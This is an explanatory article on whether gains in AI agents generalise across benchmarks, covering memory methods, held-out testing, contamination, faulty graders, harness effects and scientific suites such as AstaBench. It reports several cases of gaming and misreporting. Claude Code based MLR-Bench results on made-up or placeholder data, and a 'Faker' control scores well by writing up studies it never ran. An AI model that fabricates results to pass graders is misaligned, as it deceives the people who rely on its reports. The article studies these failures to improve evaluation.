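# Do gains in AI agents generalise? Evaluation across scientific, creative and multimodal benchmarks

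## Agents, benchmarks and what it means for a gain to generalise

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools or acting in an environment, such as a web shop, a command line or a simulated laboratory. To show that they have improved an agent, developers usually run it on a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring them. An agent whose score rises from 50% to 60% on a benchmark of customer-service tasks has improved at those tasks. Most published evaluations don't show whether it will also do better at other kinds of task, such as analysing a scientific dataset, designing a poster or reading a chart.

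### The parts of an agent

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a customer-service desk for an online shop. In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions available. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so Davis cannot do both. Davis wants whichever option saves more money, but also wants to know how much each would save. A second language model plays Davis and types these requests into a chat. The agent has to find the order, read the policy, work out that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, report both amounts and file the return.

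An agent's backbone model is the language model that reads the conversation so far and produces the next message or tool call. The scaffold, which some authors call the harness, consists of the prompts, the tools and the control code that feeds each result back to the model. The environment is the setting in which the agent acts, with its own observations, actions and rules. Here it consists of the shop's database, the shop's policy and the simulated customer. Tools belong partly to the scaffold and partly to the environment, because the shop defines what its 15 functions do (seven of them change the database) and the scaffold makes them available to the model.

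Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, treats an agent's score as a measurement of the scaffold and model working together, so a better score may come from either. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, divides the scaffold into parts that work anywhere, such as a file system or shell access, and parts that a developer designed for one family of environments. An example of the second kind is an instruction to check whether an order has already had its one allowed exchange, which may raise the score considerably in a shop environment but would not help an agent repair software.

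### From a run to a score

The ICLR blog post *Ready For General Agents?* defines a benchmark as having an environment, a set of tasks and a metric that measures whether the agent achieved each task. Some metrics are based on what the agent wrote, and others on what it changed in the environment. The difference matters because an agent can say it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation.

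The Davis task uses a verifier, a program that checks whether the agent did the job. It compares the final database with the single correct one, in which the return of the bottle is the only change, and it searches the agent's replies for the strings "54.04" and "41.64". The score is 1 if the agent passes both checks and 0 otherwise. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could score 1 despite breaking the policy, for example by filing the return without asking Davis to confirm. A verifier can also reject a good solution. Anthropic describes how its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, after finding a loophole in the policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

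Much work has no single correct end state. Graders then often use a rubric, a list of criteria that a person or another model applies to the result. Descript, which makes a video-editing agent, grades whether the agent broke anything, whether it did what the user asked and whether it did it well. A language model applies these criteria, and people periodically recalibrate it. Another option is to measure human preference by asking people to choose between two outputs or rate each one on a scale. Human judgment is slow and expensive, while model graders are cheaper but can give the same work different grades. A five-point rise in the share of tasks a verifier accepts is therefore a different quantity from a five-point rise in the share of comparisons won.

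An agent's results also vary from one attempt to the next, and benchmarks account for this in different ways. An agent with a 75% chance of success on each attempt at a task has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 42% chance of succeeding every time. Some studies report pass@k, the share of tasks solved in at least one of k attempts, which corresponds to the 98% figure. Others average over all attempts, which gives 75% for this agent. A method that makes an agent more consistent may raise the average considerably but barely change pass@k.

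### Memory methods and curricula

The most obvious way to improve an agent is to give it a stronger backbone model. Memory methods and curricula instead draw on experience with particular tasks, which raises the question of whether that experience helps with other tasks.

A memory method stores an agent's past experience outside the model's weights and supplies it in later tasks. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, gives the example of a debugging assistant that works on the same code all week. Without memory, it relearns the directory layout every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. Du describes memory as a loop. Before each action, the agent reads the stored entries relevant to its current input. Afterwards, the system updates the store based on the action and the feedback, and may add, summarise, merge or delete entries. One bad entry can mislead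 the agent for many steps.

Methods differ in what they store. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, compare four formats:

- A trajectory holds the commands the agent issued and the results that came back, without the model's reasoning.
- A workflow holds a goal and the actions that served it.
- A summary describes the task and explains in a paragraph why the attempt succeeded or failed.
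- An insight is a general lesson with file names and other particulars left out.

A trajectory from the Davis task would contain the order number and the price of the bottle. An insight might read "before acting on one of two requests, check whether the rules allow both". In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the system finds the three stored entries most similar to the new task and adds them to the agent's instructions before the agent starts. Some methods store executable skills instead. Voyager, an agent that plays the game Minecraft, saves each routine that has worked as runnable code with a description, so it can reuse the routine later. Other methods condense all their experience into one revised prompt, which is used for every later task.

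A curriculum is a chosen order or selection of training tasks. It matters most in reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) had an agent attempt each training task eight times, then adjusted its weights to favour the attempts that scored above the average for that task. They sorted the tasks into easy and hard by how often an untrained model solved them. They then compared training on easy tasks before hard ones with the reverse order, a random mixture, only the easy tasks and only the hard tasks.

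Methods that store experience in memory and methods that change the model's weights can fail differently outside the setting where the agent gained the experience. A developer can recover the original agent by emptying the memory store or stopping the agent from consulting it, but an agent with changed weights uses them in every later task.

### Four claims of rising strength

Suppose an agent has gained experience at the shop's service desk, through memory or training, and its developers report that the improvement generalises. They could mean any of the following.

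1. The agent does better on new tasks in the same environment. Another customer returns a lamp, under the same policy and with the same tools.
2. It does better on harder tasks there, e.g. for a customer with several orders and conflicting wishes.
3. It does better in a new environment of a similar kind. τ-bench also has an airline desk, with its own database, its own tools and a more complicated policy.
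4. It does better in a different domain, such as science or design.

Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the claims below it on the list. The literature has no agreed names for them. The survey *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes four levels: instructions, tasks, environments and domains. The lowest level covers rewordings of the same request, and difficulty has no level of its own. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes only two kinds of testing. Testing is in-domain if the agent faces new tasks in the environments it trained in, and cross-domain if the training and test environments do not overlap. By that definition, a move from the retail desk to the airline desk counts as cross-domain, although most people would call both customer service.

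Much of the generalisation that researchers have reported supports only the first claim. Liu and colleagues make this point about reinforcement learning, and Xi and colleagues add that training and test tasks often overlap closely. Kim and colleagues make the same observation about memory, which developers have mostly tested on the benchmark that the stored experience came from, or at least in the same task domain.

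Even the first claim can be hard to establish. *GDPevo* (2026) discusses two early memory methods, Reflexion and ExpeL, whose developers tested them on repeated tasks, or on one part of a task collection after learning from another. Those collections were not designed so that earlier tasks would teach something the later ones needed, so it is hard to attribute a higher score to learning from experience. On a repeated task, for instance, the agent may succeed because it has a second try, or because its memory store now contains most of the answer. *EvoAgentBench* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using test tasks that each share at least one reusable procedure with a training task but never repeat a training task.

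The phrase "unseen environment" needs the same care. *MemCo* (2026) reports on agents in ALFWorld, a text simulator of household chores, and divides the tasks by room into kitchen, living room, bedroom and bathroom. An environment counts as unseen if the agent under test gathered no experience there. A bathroom may therefore be unseen to an agent that has worked only in kitchens, even if a shared memory gives it notes from other agents that have worked in bathrooms. This definition is explicit and suits a study of how agents pool their experience, but a reader who sees only the phrase could easily think it means a different simulator or a setting outside the home.

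### Transfer gain

Two terms keep the main comparison straight. Held-in tests come from the source that developers used to improve the agent, and held-out tests come from a source they did not use. (Elsewhere in machine learning "held-out" often means only that the individual test items are new. New tasks from the same benchmark are held-in by the stricter usage.) The transfer gain is the mean, over the held-out tasks, of the score with the method minus the score of the same agent without it:

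transfer gain = (1/N) × Σ (score with the method − score without it)

Here N is the number of held-out tasks, and the sum runs over all of them. Gao and colleagues apply the same formula to test tasks from the same benchmarks as their training tasks, where it measures a held-in gain. The difference reflects the method only if everything else stays fixed, including the backbone model, the scaffold, the tools, the time limit and the scoring. A transfer gain below zero is called negative transfer, and it means that experience from some tasks hurts performance on others.

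In a hypothetical example, a memory method collects experience at a retail desk, and its developers then run the agent with and without the memory on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Without memory | With memory | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail desk (held-in) | 100 | 50% | 60% | +10 |
| Airline desk (held-out) | 50 | 40% | 42% | +2 |
| Chart reading (held-out) | 40 | 60% | 55% | −5 |

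The agent solves 21 of 50 tasks on the airline desk, up from 20. One extra task could easily be luck, and only repeated runs would show whether it is. The total may also hide changes in which tasks the agent solves, since four newly solved tasks and three newly failed ones would produce the same net gain. On chart reading, the agent solves two fewer tasks out of 40. The retail memories might be distracting it, but this loss is also small enough to be chance.

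The average gain depends heavily on which benchmarks are included and how they are weighted. Over all 90 held-out tasks, the transfer gain is about −1.1 points. If each held-out benchmark counts equally, it is −1.5. If the developers average all three benchmarks, including the retail desk, they can report an improvement of 2.3 points even though the average effect on the held-out benchmarks was negative. Xi and colleagues report held-in and held-out gains separately and find that the held-out gains are far smaller.

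The starting score also limits how much a method can add, because the gain cannot exceed the agent's headroom, the share of tasks it still fails. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, the model GPT-5-mini without any memory solved 91% of the tasks they drew from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, within three attempts. Adding memory could therefore have raised that score by at most nine percentage points.

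Showing that a model is good everywhere takes different evidence from showing that a method helps everywhere. A model's general ability is judged from its scores across many benchmarks, and an average can hide large differences between tasks. Zhang and colleagues cite a web agent that scored 43.1% overall, but 61.3% on forum tasks and 14.6% on content management. Testing a method requires comparing paired runs with and without it. Kim and colleagues gave agents insights from other coding benchmarks, excluding all memories from the one under test. Without memory, DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 54.2% over six benchmarks and GPT-5-mini averaged 52.3%. The insights added 2.6 points for DeepSeek V3.2 and 3.7 for GPT-5-mini, so the higher-scoring model gained less from the method.

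The claim that a method "helps everywhere" is ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a generalisable framework, which yields a strong agent in any setting for which developers supply training data, from a generalisable agent, which performs well in settings absent from its training data. The same distinction applies to memory. A method might raise retail-desk scores using memories from the retail desk, and chart-reading scores using memories from chart reading, even if the retail memories did not improve chart reading. Its developers could fairly say that the method works on both benchmarks, but they would have no evidence that experience carries over from one to the other.

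## Why a score on one benchmark may not hold on another

A score can rise for reasons specific to the benchmark. An agent may exploit a detail of the tasks, or its backbone model may have seen the answers in training, and neither advantage necessarily carries over to other benchmarks. Environments also differ in the actions they allow and the feedback they give, so even a real skill in one may not transfer to another. Researchers have documented many of these problems by auditing benchmarks one at a time. These audits can explain why a score is a poor guide to other tasks, but they don't measure how the agent performs on those tasks.

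### Overfitting and shortcuts

WebArena is a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of six websites, including Reddit, GitLab and an online shop. In 2024 the top agent on its leaderboard, STeP, solved 35.8% of the tasks, over ten percentage points more than the next-best agent. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) examined how STeP achieved this. Several of the Reddit tasks involve opening a user's profile, and STeP's developers had given it a fixed rule to do this by adding "/user/" and the person's name to the site's web address. The rule breaks if the site changes its addresses. One task may use dozens of such rules, so even a small risk of failure in each adds up.

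Kapoor and colleagues don't accuse STeP's developers of cheating. The developers were trying to build reusable routines for tasks known in advance, and fixed rules suit that aim. But anyone who uses STeP's 35.8% score to predict how the agent would do on the web at large is likely to be misled.

An agent's score on one benchmark may not hold on another because of overfitting, in which developers fit the agent so closely to a benchmark's tasks that its success does not extend beyond them. Agent benchmarks are especially vulnerable because many have only a few hundred tasks, and a developer can build knowledge of those tasks into the scaffold. In principle, an agent that only looked up stored answers could score 100%.

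Some gains depend on feedback that other tasks don't provide. Kapoor and colleagues reran three published agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, using a version in which every problem comes with example tests. They compared the agents with a simpler strategy that calls the model up to five times, with a little more randomness each time, until its code passes the example tests. The best agent was not significantly more accurate than this strategy, and one agent, LATS, cost over 50 times as much. Retrying works here because the agent can run the tests and see that it has failed. Poster design has no such tests, so an agent that scores well by retrying may be unable to repeat the gain there.

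As a remedy, Kapoor and colleagues propose a held-out set (in the wider sense of the term) that differs more from the development tasks the more general the agent is supposed to be. They sorted 33 agent benchmarks into four levels of generality and counted how many had a suitable held-out set.

| What the benchmark covers | Example | What to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable set |
|---|---|---|---|
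| One fixed kind of problem | US grade-school mathematics | New problems of the same kind | 1 of 2 |
| One task under changing conditions | Booking a flight | Changed conditions, such as a redesigned website | 4 of 10 |
| Any task in one domain | Web browsing | Whole tasks | 3 of 18 |
| Any domain | Web browsing and robotics | Whole domains | 0 of 3 |

Only eight of the 33 benchmarks had a suitable held-out set, even counting those whose developers had only said they intended to create one. Seventeen had no held-out set and no announced plan for one. The classification involved some guesswork because many developers had not made clear how general their benchmark was supposed to be.

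Benchmark developers have followed this advice only in part. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a series of puzzle benchmarks, reports state-of-the-art scores only on its semi-private and private tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). But of the 60 widely used text benchmarks studied in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), 56 were public. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found any evidence that the benchmark measures what its developers claim for only 53.4% of them, according to *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026). These surveys cover language-model benchmarks in general, so they don't update the count for agents. Keeping tasks private solves only part of the problem, because a private set of new tasks from the same source still tests only the lowest level in the table.

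### Contamination and faulty graders

For about a year and a half, AI companies routinely reported scores on SWE-bench Verified when they released a new model. The benchmark has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives a bug report and the code from before the repair, and the verifier then runs tests the agent has not seen. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after three experts had reviewed each problem. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it.

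Its audit covered 138 problems that the OpenAI model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have. For example, the tests for a problem from the code checker pylint import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the bug report, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. In another 26 problems, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. A problem from the mathematics library sympy describes one bug, but its tests check fixes for three. The remaining seven had various other faults.

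The audit concentrated on problems that o3 found hard, so its 59.4% error rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems it found are 16.4% of the 500, and there may be more among the 362 that the engineers did not review. Epoch AI, which runs its own evaluations, gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which is now labelled "Flawed".

OpenAI also looked for contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data. It had GPT-5 question versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, adapting its approach over 15 turns. Each model could reproduce parts of the human-written fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did both when given only a problem's identifier.

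Exposure can help a model pass a faulty test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only` that the description doesn't ask for. The model's reasoning referred to Django, the web framework in question, adding such a parameter around version 4.1. The 31 problems account for 6.2 points, about as much as the best published score had risen in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. The similarity between the two figures may be a coincidence, and OpenAI does not estimate how many points exposure added to any score. But remembering Django's release notes would not help an agent repair a private company's software.

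OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Its automated review had flagged 200 tasks as broken, and human engineers had counted 249. A model can still pass some broken tasks, because their tests check so little that they accept an incomplete repair. If the engineers are right, at most 482 tasks are sound, and a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least 105 broken ones.

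The test environment can also cause failures. WebArena's copy of Reddit limits how often an agent may post, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that agents are much more likely to fail the posting tasks if they attempt them one after another.

Faults like these do not always cancel out when researchers compare an agent with and without a new method. A memory built from SWE-bench problems could store the naming habits of a few Python projects, which would help the agent satisfy overly strict tests for those projects. The held-in score would then rise with no transfer gain.

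### Adapted test setups

In ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, agents play unfamiliar puzzle games without being told the rules or the goal. Their score depends on how many actions they need compared with people. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapted setup and 49.8% with the standard one. Astra therefore leads Gemini by 2.5 points with adapted setups and by 20.5 points with the standard one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with the standard setup, higher than both.

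Much of the gap comes from what the model can still access from earlier steps. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasons privately before each move. The standard setup discarded this reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model still had its recent moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised overlong histories, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

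ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes what its two setups measure. The standard setup compares models through the same minimal interface, which leaves each model to decide what to write in its notes. The adapted setup measures how well a model performs with the features its provider designed for managing long tasks. The adapted score is the better guide for someone who plans to use the model with those features. OpenAI also recommends it, although the company has an interest in the higher of the two scores. The standard score is more informative for someone who wants to know which model performs best with little help.

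Comparing scores across setups can mislead. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 99.9% with the adapted setup, and many reports contrasted this with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected the outlet's own coverage by pointing out that the lower figure came from the standard setup. On that setup GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement. The setup can also affect the score more than the amount of reasoning does. With its reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted setup, 34 points more than it scored on the standard one at maximum effort.

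Neither score is strong evidence of how an agent will perform on tasks unlike these games. ARC Prize notes that the environments are deterministic, have closed-ended goals and lack the complexity of the real world. They also have no user whose wishes an agent must interpret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted, and that feedback on the model has been mostly negative. This is a blogger's reading of user reports, not a controlled test, but it concerns an ability that ARC-AGI-3 does not measure.

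The setup also affects tests of memory methods. If a scaffold discards the model's reasoning, a method that stores notes may help mainly by making up for that loss, and it could add little where the scaffold already keeps the reasoning. Scaffolds also change over time. Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, and scores rose significantly. A memory method tested after such an upgrade needs a new baseline.

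### Saturation and headroom

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the top models and those models are close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. To measure this, they take the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, and divide it by the uncertainty of that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

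saturation index = exp(−R²)

Here n is the number of test items. The index approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to the uncertainty. If a benchmark has 400 items, the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best scores 90%, then R is about 0.22 and the index is 0.95, which falls in the "very high" band. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) puts 14 in the very high band.

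The finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated depends heavily on one choice in the formula. The usual standard error would divide by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of n so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate. With the usual formula, the index in the example drops to 0.38, which is moderate. When they made this change across their data, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, though the ranking hardly changed. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are. Its abstract also reports that saturation increases with age. The rates are 54.5% for benchmarks over five years old and 42.9% for those under two, but *EvalSafetyGap* describes this difference as not statistically significant.

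The index can be high even when a better method could still show a large gain, as when five models all score about 30%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) uses a simpler test, which counts a benchmark as saturated once a model reaches 80% accuracy. At least one family of models had passed that mark on nearly every benchmark released before 2025. Scores often fell when a harder benchmark appeared in the same domain. The new tasks may have been more difficult, or contamination may have inflated the earlier scores.

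A method that prevents a third of an agent's failures would raise a score from 40% to 60%, but from 97% to only 98%. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, that second gain is one more success, so researchers might conclude that the method does not transfer even though it works equally well on both benchmarks. Harm is easier to detect because a score of 97% can fall much further than it can rise. An average over several nearly solved benchmarks can therefore reveal negative transfer but will understate a method's benefits.

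Faulty tasks further reduce the room for improvement. An agent that solves 80.9% of SWE-bench Verified fails about 95 problems. If those included all 82 that OpenAI's reviewers found faulty, only about 13 sound problems would be left on which a better method could show a gain. The real number is probably higher, because models solve some of the faulty problems.

### Narrow benchmarks for narrow uses

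Not every agent needs to generalise. Kapoor and colleagues consider an agent that programs well in Python but in no other language, and argue that whether this is a problem depends entirely on the agent's purpose. A shop that wants an agent to handle returns has little reason to care whether the agent can read charts. Saturation may even be good news for such a buyer, since Akhtar and colleagues note that when models reach the ceiling of a valid benchmark, the task may be solved.

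Even a narrow test has to resemble the intended use, though. The shop will get new customers and may redesign its website, and small changes to a page's interface have already caused web agents to make errors. Costs measured on a benchmark can also mislead. NovelQA, a benchmark of questions about whole novels, has a model read a book once and answer all the questions together, whereas readers would usually ask them one at a time. Kapoor and colleagues compared giving the model the entire novel with retrieving only the relevant passages. The two approaches were about equally accurate, but retrieval cost half as much under the benchmark's procedure and less than a twentieth as much when the questions came separately. A developer who relied on the benchmark to build a bot for readers could therefore have picked the wrong design, even though the benchmark covered the right subject.

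Kapoor and colleagues leave open whether a claim that an agent is good in general requires a single test that spans unrelated domains, or whether it would be better to combine results from several benchmarks that each cover one domain broadly.

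## Scientific benchmarks and how they are graded

A scientist might ask an agent to find papers on a question, rerun the code from one of them, look for a pattern in a dataset, or carry out and write up a whole study. The outputs range from a list of papers to a trained model, so they need different graders. Scientific tasks can therefore be used to test a broad range of an agent's abilities within a single domain, as long as the graders are sound.

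### Tasks and graders in AstaBench

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) assembled AstaBench from 11 benchmarks in four categories (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025). It has just over 2,400 problems, about 1,900 of them for testing and the rest for development.

| Category | Benchmark | What the agent does | Test problems | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature | PaperFindingBench | Finds papers that fit a query | 267 | Known answers for some queries, a model's judgment for the rest |
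| Literature | LitQA2-FullText-Search | Finds the biology paper that answers a question | 75 | Whether the paper is among 30 results |
| Literature | LitQA2-FullText | Answers the same questions | 75 | Multiple choice |
| Literature | ScholarQA-CS2 | Writes a long answer with citations | 100 | A model checks content and citations |
| Literature | ArxivDIGESTables-Clean | Builds a table comparing papers | 100 | Share of a published table's facts that it recovers |
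| Code | SUPER-Expert | Gets a paper's poorly documented code to run | 45 | Exact match with an expert's results |
| Code | CORE-Bench-Hard | Reproduces a paper's analyses | 37 | A program checks the reported answers |
| Code | DS-1000 | Completes a piece of data-science code | 900 | Test cases |
| Data analysis | DiscoveryBench | Finds a hypothesis that a dataset supports | 239 | A model compares it with the accepted one |
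| End-to-end | E2E-Bench | Carries a study from question to report | 40 | A model applies a rubric |
| End-to-end | E2E-Bench-Hard | Does the same for more complex studies | 40 | A model applies a rubric |

DS-1000 supplies almost half of the test problems, but the overall score is the plain average of the four categories. DS-1000 therefore counts for a twelfth of the overall score, while DiscoveryBench, the only benchmark in its category, counts for a quarter. A method that added ten points on DiscoveryBench would raise the overall score by 2.5 points, three times as much as the same gain on DS-1000.

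The suite's search tool returns only papers from before a fixed date, such as 1 June 2025 for PaperFindingBench, so later papers can't change the right answers and all agents that use the tool search the same set of papers. Several commercial agents searched with their own tools, so their scores also depend on what those tools can find. SciConBench, from Princeton, tests how well agents draw conclusions from the literature. It lets them search the open web but blocks the experts' answers. The best agent in its first results scored 0.337 out of 1 on a measure that combines how many of the agent's facts were right with how many of the expected facts it found.

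Long answers are among the hardest outputs to grade. For ScholarQA-CS2, a model checks whether the answer covers the necessary points, whether each paragraph is relevant, whether the citations support the claims, and whether any claims lack support. The score is the average of these four measures. Bragg and colleagues had a model collect the necessary points from the answers of ten systems, including those under test. When they left five systems out of this step, one at a time, three of them lost 2.5 points on average, so an agent tested later may score slightly too low. In comparisons where human experts had a clear favourite, the automatic scores agreed with them 68.1% of the time.

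A high mark for content also doesn't guarantee that a text is useful. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of two systems that write literature surveys. The first system scored higher for content, with 4.42 out of 5 against 4.20, but its surveys scored lower when a model had to answer detailed questions using only the surveys, with 1.97 out of 10 against 3.19.

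Graders need to check more than whether code runs. Zhang and colleagues report that on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-driven tasks, one Claude-based agent's programs ran without error 92.2% of the time but did the task correctly only 32.4% of the time.

DiscoveryBench asks questions such as how urban land use affected the spread of introduced plants in Catalonia. A model compares the agent's hypothesis with the accepted one on three points: the context, the variables and the relationship between them. It then multiplies the three scores, so an agent that earns 0.8 on each gets 0.51 overall. Agents may earn some of this credit without analysing data. In an early test, Llama-3 scored 11.5 without seeing the data and 12.1 when it could write code to analyse them. The wording of the question and the descriptions of the data were evidently enough to earn most of its score. Both scores were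 low, though, and they don't show that better agents earn their points the same way.

For the end-to-end studies, a model examines the report, the code and the other files the agent produced. A step passes if at least one of these supports it and none contradicts it. Checking the code and files matters because in 16% of the judgments they contradicted an item that the report seemed to satisfy. In another benchmark, MLR-Bench, the developers found that the agent Claude Code had based results on made-up or placeholder data in eight of ten tasks.

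Even with this check, an agent can earn points by making up a convincing study. Bragg and colleagues tested this with a control called Faker, a model that writes up a study without carrying it out. Faker scored 39.2% on E2E-Bench, compared with 30.0% for a simple GPT-5 agent that attempted the work, though the margins of error overlap. Faker scored 25.4% on E2E-Bench-Hard and completed no study in full on either benchmark. A score of 40% on E2E-Bench is therefore weak evidence that an agent can do research.

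### Scores by category

Bragg and colleagues tested 57 agents in 22 architectural classes. A class is a scaffold design that can run with different backbone models. Many agents can do only one kind of task. The table gives percentage scores for five agents that attempted all 11 benchmarks.

| Scaffold | Model | Overall | Literature | Code | Data analysis | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
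| Asta v0 | Several | 53.0 | 62.2 | 47.6 | 33.2 | 68.8 |
| ReAct | GPT-5 | 44.0 | 54.6 | 55.0 | 30.5 | 36.1 |
| ReAct | o3 | 39.4 | 46.8 | 49.3 | 33.7 | 28.0 |
| Smolagents Coder | GPT-5 | 37.5 | 46.0 | 30.9 | 26.7 | 46.5 |
| ReAct | GPT-5-mini | 31.6 | 36.5 | 50.5 | 26.9 | 12.6 |

ReAct is a simple loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool and reads the result. With GPT-5-mini, it scored higher than Asta v0 on code but reached 12.6% on end-to-end studies, against Asta v0's 68.8%. Choosing between them on code scores alone would therefore have meant picking the weaker agent for end-to-end studies.

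Asta v0's lead is also weaker evidence of general skill than it seems, because Ai2 built it to identify each task's type and pass the task to a specialist agent for that type. Its high average shows that Ai2 had good specialists for literature search and for carrying out whole studies, but one specialist's skill need not carry over to another.

An agent's score depends on its scaffold as well as its model, and the better scaffold can differ between benchmarks. With GPT-5, ReAct solved 41.1% of SUPER-Expert, while Smolagents Coder, which acts by writing code, solved 3.6%. On E2E-Bench, Smolagents Coder scored 62.8% and ReAct scored 30.0%. ReAct scored higher again on E2E-Bench-Hard, which has the same kind of task and the same grading, with 42.1% to Smolagents Coder's 30.3%, although that difference is within the margin of error.

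Replacing the backbone model gives equally uneven gains. When Bragg and colleagues replaced o3 with GPT-5 in the ReAct scaffold, the score rose by 24.8 points on SUPER-Expert and by 21.1 on E2E-Bench-Hard. It fell on four of the 11 benchmarks, and the drop on CORE-Bench-Hard was 10.9 points. CORE-Bench-Hard has only 37 problems, so that drop amounts to four problems and could be due to chance. GPT-5 also lowered the scores of several specialist agents. Bragg and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have tuned GPT-5 for ReAct-style work, but they did not test this.

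These scores come from 2025 models, so they no longer show how well the best agents perform, though they still show how unevenly a gain can spread across scientific tasks.

### How small failures add up

An end-to-end study in AstaBench typically has 10 to 15 required steps, such as obtaining a dataset, building a baseline and testing whether a difference is statistically significant. If an agent has a 70% chance of success at each step and the steps are independent, its chance of completing all of them is:

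- 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 2.8% for ten steps
- 0.7¹⁵ ≈ 0.5% for fifteen steps

In 2025, Asta Panda, Ai2's agent for carrying out whole studies, passed an average of 70.5% of the steps on E2E-Bench and 68.2% on E2E-Bench-Hard. But it completed none of the 40 studies on E2E-Bench and one of 40 (about 3%) on E2E-Bench-Hard. The highest completion rate in the paper was 5%, by another Ai2 agent on E2E-Bench.

The calculation also shows how much the size of a gain depends on the measure. If a method raised the success rate per step from 70% to 80%, the step score would rise by ten points, while the chance of completing a ten-step study would almost quadruple, to 10.7%. To complete half of all ten-step studies, an agent would need a success rate of about 93% per step.

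However, steps are rarely independent. In SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, scientists divided 65 problems into 288 parts, an average of between four and five per problem. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.0% of the parts. If its successes were independent, it would have solved about 0.3% of whole problems, but it solved 4.6%. Some of the gap arises because some problems have fewer parts than others, but successes probably also cluster within problems, because a model that knows the science behind a problem can use it in every part.

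*BixBench3* (Koch, 2026) found something similar in biology. An agent receives the raw data of a published study, 67 GB on average, and must follow a general plan to produce four to 14 output files. A program compares each file with the published version. Across 13 models, outputs that come directly from the raw data scored 0.30 on average, and outputs that need three or more stages scored 0.24. If each stage had an independent 30% chance of success, a three-stage output would succeed less than 3% of the time. The comparison is rough, because later outputs may tolerate small errors in earlier ones and the two groups contain different analyses, but it suggests that agents that get the early stages right usually get the later ones right too.

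### Qiushi Engine on E2E-Bench-Hard

Completion rates have since risen above zero. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent from Zhejiang University, running on a DeepSeek model, scored 81.6% and completed four of the 40 studies in full. The studies had 12.7 rubric items on average. If success on each item were independent, the expected completion rate would be about 7.6%, or three studies, which is close to the actual four.

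Ten per cent is about three times the best rate on E2E-Bench-Hard in the 2025 paper, but the difference is only three studies. The average score is stronger evidence of progress. The next-ranked agent on the leaderboard of 4 September 2026 was Ai2's customised ReAct scaffold, which scored 65.5% with Claude Opus 4.7.

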